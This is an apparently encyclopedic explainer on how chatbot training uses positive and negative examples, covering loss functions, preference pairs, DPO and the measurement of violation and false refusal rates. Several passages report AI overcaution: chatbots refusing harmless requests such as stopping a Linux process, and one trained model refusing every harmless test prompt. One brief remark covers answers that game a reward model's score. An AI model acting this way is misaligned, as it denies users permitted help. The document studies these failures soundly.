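# Positive and negative examples in chatbot training: selection, balance and overcorrection

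## Positive examples, negative examples and the ratios between them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. A newly built language model will continue almost any text in almost any manner, so developers train it further on examples of conversation. This training raises the probability of positive examples, which are answers worth imitating, and lowers the probability of negative examples, which are answers to avoid, such as an insult, an invented fact or instructions for a crime. Researchers also call positive examples accepted, chosen or desirable, and negative examples rejected or undesirable.

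The mix of positive and negative examples matters because a model generalises from the data it is trained on. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) recalls chatbots in 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program. This is overcorrection, in which a model avoids acceptable behaviour that resembles what training discouraged. Lambert attributes these refusals to the developers' data guidelines, which set the balance between safety and helpfulness, and to settings added at deployment, rather than to the training method itself.

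### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × …

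An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. Long answers have very small probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Making an answer more probable means adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to increase this sum.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to do that. Developers collect requests with good answers, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each answer token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the tokens the model found least likely have the most effect on training. The initial training on web text uses the same loss, but for fine-tuning, Lambert explains, developers leave the request's tokens out of it so that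 the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

### What imitation leaves out

Every example in supervised fine-tuning is positive, so training affects bad answers only indirectly. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, raising the probability of the right token lowers the combined probability of the others. But the loss doesn't specifically target bad answers, which often share a topic, tone, format and much of their vocabulary with good ones. Training that makes a good answer more likely can therefore make a bad one more likely too.

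Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, observed this when they fine-tuned a small model with 350 million parameters on a public collection of paired answers, using only the better answer from each pair. The probability of the worse answers rose alongside that of the better ones, and sometimes ended up higher. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found a milder version when they fine-tuned a model twenty times larger on correct answers to school science questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 60% to 66%, but the probability of plausible wrong answers hardly fell. Imitating good answers didn't make bad ones much less likely in either experiment. The results differ on whether bad answers become more likely or stay about as likely as before, which may well depend on how closely the good and bad answers resemble each other.

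A developer can still discourage behaviour through imitation by training the model on a substitute, such as a polite refusal of a dangerous request. The model then learns what to write in that situation without being trained on the answer it should avoid. Methods that use negative examples train the model against the unwanted answer itself. The oldest one relevant to chatbots, the unlikelihood loss, adds a term that directly lowers the probability of unwanted words.

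### Pairs, ratings and rewards

Most negative examples come from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. The better answer serves as the positive example and the other as the negative example. Lambert points out that the chosen answer isn't necessarily correct, since both may be wrong and the label only marks which is less wrong.

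When chatbot users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, they label a single answer rather than comparing two. These labels can therefore come in any ratio of positive to negative, whereas a comparison pair always contains one positive and one negative example.

Developers can train the chatbot on such data directly, or they can first train a reward model. This is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, a score for how good an answer is. Training on preference pairs fits the scores to the formula

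P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) = σ(score of chosen − score of rejected),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then writes its own answers to a set of requests, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm raises the probability of answers that score above some baseline, such as the average for that request, and lowers the probability of those that score below it. The chatbot's own answers thus serve as positive and negative examples.

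A reward model only approximates human judgement, so training hard against it can produce answers that score well but read badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from the reference model's. Developers can also use the reference model to measure how much training has changed an answer's probability. If an answer had a probability of 0.36 under the reference model and has 0.54 now, training has made it 1.5 times as likely.

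### Four quantities that share a name

Papers on this subject often use "the ratio" of good to bad or safe to unsafe data to mean different things. An invented data set of 10,000 answers, each labeled positive or negative, helps to distinguish these meanings. Of these answers, 800 are safety data, with two answers to each of 400 requests that are dangerous or look dangerous. The other 9,200 concern everyday matters such as cooking and spreadsheets.

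| Requests | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| 240 harmful requests | 240 refusals | 240 answers that comply |
| 160 harmless requests that look harmful | 160 helpful answers | 160 refusals |
| Everyday requests | 7,600 good answers | 1,600 poor answers |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 |

A harmful request might ask for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords, and a harmless one might ask how to recognise such an email. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is a positive example after the first request and a negative example after the second. The label applies to the request and answer together, so training has to make the same sentence more likely after the first request and less likely after the second.

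Any of four figures could be taken for this data set's ratio. The effective weight also depends on how the loss counts each example. For instance, the developer might count each negative example twice.

| Quantity | What goes into it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-to-negative ratio | 8,000 positive answers, 2,000 negative answers | 4 to 1 |
| Refuse-to-comply ratio | 240 requests to refuse, 160 sensitive-looking requests to answer | 3 to 2 |
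| Safety share | 800 safety answers out of 10,000 | 8% |
| Effective weight | 8,000 × 1 for positives, 2,000 × 2 for negatives | 8,000 against 4,000, or 2 to 1 |

These figures can change independently. If the developer adds another 10,000 everyday answers, four-fifths of them positive, the safety share halves to 4% and the rest of the table stays the same. If the developer replaces 80 harmless requests with harmful ones and relabels the answers to match, only the refuse-to-comply ratio changes, rising to 4 to 1. Counting each negative example four times instead of twice makes the effective weights equal, at 8,000 each, without adding or removing any answers.

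In preference pairs, weight is the only one of these levers that can shift the balance between good and bad answers, because each pair contains one of each. Hong and colleagues, for example, combined imitation of the chosen answer with a term that sets it against the rejected one, and multiplied that term by 0.1 to 0.25 in their larger models. The effective weight is only nominal, however, because a pair's influence also depends on the gap between its two scores. Under the reward model's formula above, a pair with equal scores has a push of 0.5, while a pair in which the chosen answer already leads by 4 points has a push of about 0.02, so a thousand easy pairs can have less total influence than fifty hard ones.

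Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, varied the safety share from 0.5% to 9% by adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones. They used supervised fine-tuning, so their data had no negative examples and therefore no positive-to-negative ratio. Other studies involve several of these quantities. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report three that someone could quote as "the ratio". In their experiments at OpenAI, human-labelled safety data made up about 1% of the reward model's training data. The reinforcement learning stage used equal numbers of requests the model should refuse outright and requests it should answer. In a first version of the reward data, refusals served as positive examples three times as often as they served as negative ones.

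That last figure is the positive-to-negative ratio for refusals alone, and it can be badly skewed even when all four quantities in the table look reasonable. Suppose the annotators had marked down rambling answers instead of refusals for the 160 harmless requests. Every total would stay the same, but refusals would appear 240 times as positive examples and never as negative ones, so no example would directly teach the model to avoid a refusal. Mu and colleagues had a partial form of this problem. Only a third of their harmless requests had a refusal among the badly ranked answers, and the chatbot they trained on this data refused every harmless request in their test set.

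### Two error rates

Two rates measure the outcome of such training. The violation rate is the share of harmful requests that get a disallowed answer, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) treats false refusal as a counter-metric to violations and measures it on borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. One such prompt is a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend.

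*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known public test of false refusals. It contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, all of which share vocabulary with unsafe ones. "Where can I buy a can of coke?" tests whether a model confuses the drink with the drug. Another is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts, which Röttger and colleagues made by changing as few words as possible in the safe ones, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person.

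The unsafe half is there because either rate is easy to perfect on its own. A model that refuses everything has a violation rate of 0%, since it never gives a disallowed answer, but its false refusal rate is 100%. A model that answers everything has the opposite scores. The over-refusing chatbot of Mu and colleagues got its "perfect" safety result this way. A model that refuses 70% of requests at random will have a false refusal rate of about 70% and a violation rate of about 30%, and the two rates will add up to about 100% whatever percentage it refuses. Only a model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests can bring the sum well below that.

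The chatbots that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2023 came close to both extremes. Llama 2, with Meta's original standing instructions, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part, and complied fully with none of the unsafe ones. An early Mistral model refused fewer than 2% of the safe prompts, even counting partial refusals, but complied fully with most of the unsafe ones. These models are long obsolete. XSTest also consists of short English questions, so a good score on it is weaker evidence than a bad one.

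Newer work suggests that the two rates need not trade off across models in general. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated care robot and gave them harmful and benign instructions. The mean false refusal rate was 11.9%, and it had almost no correlation with the violation rate (−0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation was much stronger within single model families, though the samples were small: −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models. In both families, the versions that violated less tended to refuse more benign instructions.

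Both rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues read the answers by hand and distinguished full from partial refusals. Together, these made up 59.6% of Llama 2's answers to the safe prompts when counted by hand. For the same answers, the figure was 48.4% with a search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and 36% with GPT-4 as judge. The phrase search also wrongly counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry". All three methods identified the same models as the most and least cautious, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

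Later tests have changed both the judge and the categories. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a trained classifier as the judge and computes false refusals over only the 250 safe prompts of XSTest. When the software cannot read a verdict, it counts the response as a non-refusal, which can make the reported rate too low. *FalseReject* (2025) adds a middle category for answers that acknowledge a danger, leave out the harmful part and still help with the rest. It counts such an answer as a success whether the request was harmful or harmless.

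## Unlikelihood training: lowering the probability of unwanted words

Language models of the late 2010s often repeated themselves. Given the start of a passage about an impending crash, one wrote "We're going to crash" over and over until it reached its length limit. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, attributed this repetition to the usual training loss and proposed adding an unlikelihood loss to it. Their baseline model was trained on Wikipedia articles with the usual loss alone. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

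### The loss and its weight

At each position in a text, unlikelihood training takes one or more negative tokens, which the model should not write there, and adds a penalty for each to the usual loss:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α × [sum of log(1 − p(negative token))]

The penalty −log(1 − p) is close to zero when the model assigns the negative token almost no probability. It is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.99. All the penalties are multiplied by α (alpha), so the effective weight of the negative examples depends on both α and how many there are. Setting α to zero removes the penalties and leaves ordinary imitation.

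Welleck and colleagues needed no human labels, because their negative tokens were all the words that had already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. That exception matters because 49% of the words in their human-written text also occurred among the preceding 128 words.

A second version trains the model on text it has generated. The model continues a passage for 100 tokens, and every token that belongs to a repeated phrase becomes a negative token. Welleck and colleagues used equal numbers of these updates and ordinary ones. A total of 1,500 updates was enough, compared with up to 150,000 for the original training.

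Under greedy decoding, the first version cut repeated four-word sequences from 44% to 28%, and adding the second cut them to 6%. Under beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one, the two together cut repeats from 52% to 1.3%. The paper's reported 97% reduction compares the baseline under greedy decoding with the new model under beam search. When both models use the same decoding method, the reduction is 87% for greedy decoding and 98% for beam search.

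The model's general ability declined only slightly. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text, rose from 25.6 to 26.7. A perplexity of 25 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. In 82% of comparisons, crowdworkers preferred the new model's continuations to the baseline's.

### How the penalty moves probabilities

A language model doesn't output probabilities directly. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit z, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

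p_i = exp(z_i) / [sum of exp(z_k) over all tokens k]

The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit shows how training will move that logit. A positive gradient means that training lowers it, a negative one that training raises it. Let p be the probability of the negative token and p_j that of any other token. The slope of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p). The softmax function contributes two further slopes: p changes by p(1 − p) per unit of the negative token's own logit, and by −p × p_j per unit of another token's logit. Multiplying the slopes gives:

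- gradient on the negative token's logit: p
- gradient on any other token's logit: −p_j × p/(1 − p)

In an example vocabulary of three tokens, the bad token has a probability of 0.6 and the others have 0.3 and 0.1. The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The last column of the table shows the probabilities after one large step, in which each logit moves by the full size of its gradient.

| Token | Probability | Gradient on its logit | Probability after the step |
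|---|---|---|---|
| Bad token | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| First alternative | 0.3 | −0.45 | 0.51 |
| Second alternative | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.13 |

The three gradients add up to zero. Most of the probability taken from the bad token goes to the first alternative, which the step raises from three times to four times as likely as the second. The penalty alone contains no information about what the model should write instead, so the model's next most likely token becomes more likely, whether or not it is any better.

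The usual loss supplies that information. Suppose the first alternative is the correct token and α is 1. The usual loss has gradients of 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1 on the three logits, so the combined gradients are 1.2, −1.15 and −0.05. Nearly all of the upward push goes to the correct token. The second alternative's logit, which would fall under the usual loss alone, rises slightly. Welleck and colleagues show that with α at 1, the logits of all tokens other than the correct and negative ones rise once the negative token's probability exceeds one half.

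### Minimising the log-probability directly

A more obvious way to discourage a reply is to reverse the usual loss and minimise log p, as *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) did. For a single token, this pushes the logits in exactly the same direction as the unlikelihood loss, but with a different strength. The gradient on the bad token's logit is 1 − p for log p and p for the unlikelihood loss.

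| Probability of the bad token | Push under unlikelihood | Push under log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood training pushes less strongly against an unwanted token as the token becomes less likely. If training instead minimizes log p, where p is the token's probability, the push grows towards 1 as the token becomes rarer. Because log p has no lower limit, training can continue to suppress a token that the model would almost never have written, so this method needs a separate limit on the suppression.

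He and Glass followed each negative update with an ordinary update on a good reply. In their work on malicious replies, they began with a list of 500 hostile sentences, such as "i will kill you", and ran a search algorithm to find inputs that made a small dialogue model likely to produce them. A sentence counted as a hit if the model gave its words at least as much probability as it gave the words of real replies on average. They lowered the probability of each hit only until it fell below that average, then searched for new inputs.

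On technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, the hit rate fell from 16.4% to zero for listed sentences, and from 12.6% to 2% for similar sentences the model had not trained on. Generalisation was weaker on transcribed phone calls, where the rate for unseen sentences fell from 27.6% to 13.4%. Adding 2,000 machine-made paraphrases to the training list lowered that rate to 2.6%, so the variety of negative examples mattered a good deal.

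He and Glass also tackled generic replies. Their phone-call model gave the same reply to 37% of inputs. They treated any reply that made up more than a set share of recent output as a negative example. With that share set at 1%, the most common reply fell to 9.8% of the total, about the same as in human conversation (10%). The new replies were more varied but sometimes had nothing to do with the input. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, later noted that negative training misses infrequent generic replies and can introduce rare replies that are meaningless. Both problems are to be expected from a method that defines a bad reply by its frequency and does not specify a replacement.

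### From repeated words to contradictory replies

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, brought the unlikelihood loss to dialogue. They kept the formula and changed the choice of negative tokens to suit each fault:

- **Copying.** The model writes a reply, and each token in a phrase that already appeared in the conversation or its background text becomes a negative token.
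- **Repetition.** The same rule applies to phrases that appeared earlier in the reply itself.
- **Overused words.** Every token the model writes is a candidate, with a penalty that depends on how much more often the model uses that word than people do.

They tested the first two on ConvAI2, a collection of small talk in which each speaker plays a character described in a few sentences. Training against both faults at once reduced copying from the context by 69% and repetition within replies by 89%. Perplexity stayed about the same, and word overlap with human replies fell slightly, from 0.199 to 0.193.

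However, fixing one fault could worsen another. On a data set of conversations based on Wikipedia passages, penalizing only copying roughly halved it, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. When both copying and repetition were penalized, repetition was 0.9%.

In their experiment on overused words, Li and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into four classes, which make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of human usage, and raised α in steps from 1 to 1,000.

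| Model | Frequent words | Medium | Rare | Rarest | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | – |
| Imitation only | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 11.4 |
| α = 10 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% | 11.9 |
| α = 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 12.5 |
| α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.4 |

At the highest setting, the model used frequent words about as often as people do, but its perplexity had risen from 11.4 to 14.4 and its word overlap with human replies had dropped to 0.174. Its use of the rarest words hardly increased. Most of the freed probability went to words of medium frequency, which the model already used more often than people do at an α of 10. This fits the gradient, which raises the probability of the most likely alternatives most.

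The individual penalties here are tiny, so an α of 1,000 is less extreme than it looks. For a word that makes up 5% of the model's output and 4% of human text, the formula gives a factor of about 0.011, which α raises to about 11. Values of α from different papers are therefore comparable only if the penalties they multiply are of similar size.

Software can count repetition and word frequency, but contradiction depends on meaning. To reduce contradictions, Li and colleagues used whole replies as negative examples. They took pairs of sentences that people had labelled as consistent or contradictory, trained on the consistent ones in the usual way and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the contradictory ones. The training set had about 310,000 positive examples and 110,000 negative ones, a ratio of nearly 3 to 1.

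Before this training, the model often gave contradictions a higher probability than sensible replies, probably because they share so many words with the sentence they contradict. After a speaker said "I do not like running though", "I love running" had a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, where lower means more probable. After the training, the figures were 226.9 and 9.4. The model gave a neutral reply a higher probability than a contradiction 18% of the time before the training and 78% after. In full conversations, the figure rose from 37% to 70%. Perplexity on ordinary small talk rose by only about half a point.

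These tests compared the probabilities of ready-made replies from the same source as the training data. They show that the model learned to rank such replies, but they are weaker evidence about how often it would contradict itself in replies it writes itself. The models were also very small by current standards, and looping and blatant self-contradiction in small talk are no longer the main concerns in chatbot training.

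### The innocent words in a bad reply

In "I love running", only the word "love" creates the contradiction, but the loss also penalises "I", "running" and the full stop. The same problem occurs in longer replies, since most of the words in a fraudulent email could appear in any email. The unlikelihood push on a token equals the token's probability, so it is strongest on the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability, and these are often punctuation, word endings and fixed phrases.

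Positive examples repair some of the damage, and the formula shows how much. Suppose good and bad replies to the same request all begin with "I", with r good replies for every bad one. The loss on that first word is then −r × log p − α × log(1 − p), which is lowest at

p = r/(r + α)

With equal numbers and an α of 1, training drives the probability of "I" towards 0.5, although every reply in the data starts with it. With a positive-to-negative ratio of 4 to 1, the probability approaches 0.8, and with equal numbers and an α of 0.1, it approaches 0.91. The result depends on the effective weight of the two classes, so a developer can protect shared words by adding good replies or lowering α. If training instead minimises log p for the negative examples, the opposing pushes on a shared word partly cancel, and its probability rises or falls depending only on which class has the greater effective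 weight.

He and Glass ran into this problem in both of their experiments. Training against hostile sentences sometimes made common words improbable even in normal text, especially when the good replies had a low weight. To remedy this, they exempted "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the token that ends a reply, so that in "i hate you" only "hate" received a negative update.

He and Glass's work on generic replies includes a small case of overcorrection. The end token appeared in every negative example, so the model learned to avoid stopping and produced long, ungrammatical sentences. Exempting the end token completely made replies extremely short, so they settled on a tenth of the normal penalty.

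A list of exempt words works only when someone can write it in advance. In *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead used the model's predictions to decide which words to penalise. Their chatbots had to use information from a given passage in conversation but tended to copy the passage. In 66% of replies from one widely used model, at least 16 words in a row came from the passage, compared with 6.5% of human replies. Penalising all the passage's words would have discouraged the chatbot from using the information at all, so at each position Yang and colleagues penalised only the passage word with the highest probability, and reduced the penalty as that probability fell.

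They also repeated a warning from earlier work that too large an α can lower the probability of the correct token. Any such drop would have to come from training at other positions, since all predictions depend on the same parameters. At the token's own position, both terms of the gradient push its probability up.

### Naming a replacement

The unlikelihood loss spreads its upward push over the whole vocabulary. The CRINGE loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, developed at Meta, sets each bad token against one specific alternative. The training data rarely show what the right word would have been, so the method draws one at random from the model's own most probable tokens, leaving out the bad one and favouring the likelier candidates. The loss is

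log(1 + exp(z_bad − z_alternative))

In the three-token example, the bad token has a probability of 0.6, and the draw might pick the token with a probability of 0.3 as the alternative. The gradient on the bad token's logit is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67, and the gradient on the alternative's logit is −0.67. The third token's logit doesn't change. Both gradients shrink towards zero once the bad token is much less likely than the alternative, even if the bad token's probability is still sizeable. Preference losses compare whole answers in a similar way.

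Adolphs and colleagues compared the unlikelihood and CRINGE losses on a chatbot with 400 million parameters. A classifier judged 59.4% of the original model's replies to hostile messages safe, compared with 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after CRINGE training. On a test of contradictions, the share of consistent replies was 79.3% for the original model, 92.3% after unlikelihood training and 95.3% after CRINGE training. CRINGE's advantage was smaller on conversations that users had marked as good or bad, where word overlap with human replies was 17.8% for CRINGE and 17.5% for unlikelihood.

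They then had the trained chatbot write new replies, used a classifier to label them as positive or negative examples, and trained it again on the enlarged data. This raised the safety score to 99.9%. That score calls for some caution because the same classifier supplied the labels and did the scoring, although a separate toxicity detector showed the same pattern. In the three sample exchanges in the paper, the CRINGE model answers each hostile message with a variant of "I'm sorry". Its score on ordinary small talk didn't fall, so there is no sign that its replies became bland in general.

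CRINGE depends on the model having an acceptable alternative among its most likely words. If the likely alternatives are also bad, the loss raises the probability of one of them, as the unlikelihood loss would. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They also found that removing a fault such as contradiction sometimes lowered performance on other dialogue. Adjusting α and the number of rounds controls this trade-off.

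Some faults don't belong to any particular token. A classifier may rate a whole reply as toxic without indicating which part is toxic. For such cases, *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) added reinforcement learning to the unlikelihood loss, with higher rewards for continuations that repeat themselves less.

The combination reduced repeated four-word sequences in a small GPT-2 model from 5.6% to between 0.5% and 0.9% under greedy decoding. With more random token selection, the unlikelihood loss alone brought repetition below 1%, and the extra step made little difference. Lagutin and colleagues tested only repetition, which is easy to count, and left toxicity and bias to later work.

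### Uses in 2026

Researchers still use the unlikelihood loss, especially for mathematical reasoning. One advantage is that it doesn't need a good and a bad answer to the same question, as training on preference pairs does. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on 50,000 correct solutions to which the model assigned fairly low probability and 50,000 wrong ones to which it assigned high probability. They wanted the models to try a wide range of approaches during later reinforcement learning.

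They set α, the weight on the negative examples, to 0.0001. There was one negative example for each positive one, but the positive examples nominally had 10,000 times the weight. They justify this small value by arguing that the gradient can explode, because the gradient on the other tokens contains the factor p/(1 − p), which reaches 99 when the bad token has a probability p of 0.99. But this factor multiplies the other tokens' probabilities, which add up to only 1 − p, or 0.01 in this case. The gradients on the other tokens' logits therefore have a total size of 0.99, and this total can never exceed 1.

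A more likely reason for the small α is that the unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on high-probability tokens and the usual loss on low-probability ones. At a probability of 0.95, the unlikelihood loss pushes a token down with a strength of 0.95, while the usual loss pushes a correct token up with a strength of only 0.05. Wrong solutions chosen for their high probability consist largely of such tokens, so they would dominate the training if the two losses had equal weights.

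The experiments support a small α, although accuracy did not fall steadily as α rose. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 35.4% of problems with α at 0.0001, 26.7% at 0.0003 and 30.2% at 0.0005. Leaving out the wrong solutions gave 35.0%.

Across six benchmarks, the negative examples slightly lowered average accuracy before reinforcement learning, from 26.2% to 25.6%, and slightly raised it afterwards, from 28.4% to 29.0%. A second model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 41.3% after reinforcement learning with or without the negative examples. Conventional fine-tuning followed by the same reinforcement learning reached 22.7% for the first model and 37.8% for the second, so nearly all of the improvement came from the choice of correct solutions.

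*Self-Play Enhancement via Advantage-Weighted Refinement in Online Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also addresses the problem of penalizing harmless words. It combines ordinary training on successful answers with an unlikelihood loss on failed ones, but applies the loss only to selected tokens in the last part of the answer, chosen partly by the model's confidence in them.

*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself to find which tokens to penalise. The model solves a problem, then writes an instruction that would lead to a plausible mistake, for example by describing a student who skips a necessary check. A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of each token in the solution with and without that instruction. The method penalises only the tokens that the instruction makes more probable, in proportion to the increase.

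Pei and colleagues also replace −log(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p), which never exceeds 1. The gradient on the token's logit becomes

increase × p(1 − p)/(2 − p)²

The part after the multiplication sign is largest when p is about two-thirds and shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. For example, the careless instruction might raise the probability of a comma from 0.99 to 0.991 and that of the word "obviously" from 0.2 to 0.5. Plain unlikelihood would then push the comma down about five times as hard as the word, while the new formula would push down about 1,500 times as hard on the word as on the comma.

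Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 percentage points for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 points for the one with 4 billion and 6.0 points for the one with 8 billion. Training collapsed midway without a small additional penalty for moving away from the reference model.

It is less certain that the method works by singling out flawed reasoning. Even with the filter, style tokens received on average 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as tokens with mathematical content. When Pei and colleagues replaced the careless instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage, the gains were nearly as large.

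## Training on pairs of good and bad answers

Unlikelihood training uses a fixed weight, α, to set how strongly negative examples affect the model. In training on pairs, the loss instead depends on how much more probable the model makes the chosen answer than the rejected answer to the same request, so the rejected answer has less effect as the model learns to distinguish the two. CRINGE applies this comparison to single tokens, and other methods apply it to whole answers.

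### A required margin

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained a summarisation model at Google on human comparisons of summaries, with this loss:

loss = max(0, δ − log P(chosen) + log P(rejected)) − λ × log P(target)

The first part penalises a pair unless the chosen answer is sufficiently more probable than the rejected one. Zhao and colleagues set the required margin, δ (delta), to 1, so the penalty stops once the chosen answer is about 2.7 times as probable. The second part, weighted by λ (lambda), trains the model to imitate a target answer, either a human-written summary or the best of several summaries from the model itself.

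A separate ranking model ranked the original fine-tuned model's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones 45% of the time. Further training to imitate only the chosen summaries raised this to 52%, while training with the margin loss on human comparisons raised it to 83%, so the rejected summaries made a large difference. Part of the gain may come from length. The average summary grew from 24 words to 31 with imitation and 41 with the margin loss, and it kept growing as training went on.

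A variant trained on ranked pairs of the model's own summaries was more stable. Human judges picked its summary as the best of four 73% of the time, compared with 5% for a model trained only to imitate its own best summaries. They also favoured its summaries among those of similar length.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no fixed margin. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual goal of reinforcement learning for chatbots, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The strength of that penalty is β (beta). For any given reward, the model that does best on this goal follows a known formula:

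P(answer) = P_ref(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

P_ref is the probability under the reference model. Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives:

reward = β × log(P(answer) / P_ref(answer)) + β × log Z

Only the difference between two rewards counts in the reward model's formula, so Z, which is the same for both answers to a request, cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities of the two answers under the model and the reference model:

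loss = −log σ(margin)

margin = β × [log(P(chosen) / P_ref(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected))]

Training therefore requires no separate reward model, and the chatbot doesn't have to write new answers along the way.

In this example, a request has a chosen answer, a rejected answer and a range of other possible answers. Real answers have far smaller probabilities than the ones below, but the arithmetic is the same. β is 0.1, a common setting.

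| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.626 |
| Outcome B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.626 |

Training starts from the reference model, so both ratios are 1, the margin is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. In outcome A, the chosen answer's probability has doubled and the rejected answer's has halved. Their ratios differ by a factor of 4, the logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and the margin is 0.139. In outcome B, the chosen answer's probability has halved and the rejected answer's has fallen to an eighth. The ratios again differ by a factor of 4, so the loss is the same as in outcome A, although the model now gives some other answer 80% of the time.

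The gradient shows how training gets there:

gradient = −β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log P(chosen) − ∇ log P(rejected)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that would raise a quantity fastest. Each step moves against the gradient, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) is the pair's weight, which shrinks as the margin grows, as in a reward model. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that the weight starts at one half for every pair. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.12 when the two log-ratios differ by 20, and to 0.007 when they differ by 50. If the model has moved in the wrong direction, the weight exceeds one half. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

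### Equal numbers, unequal force

Training on pairs uses one good answer for every bad one. Methods such as KTO remove this restriction by labelling each answer separately. DPO also gives both answers in a pair the same weight, but they can still change the model's token probabilities by very different amounts.

DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. In either answer, the push on a token with probability p is 1 − p times the pair's weight. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.9 and the rejected one 0.05, the pushes are 0.1 and 0.95 times the weight. Successful training widens this difference, because the chosen token becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. Only the pair's weight can slow this process, and it scales both pushes by the same factor.

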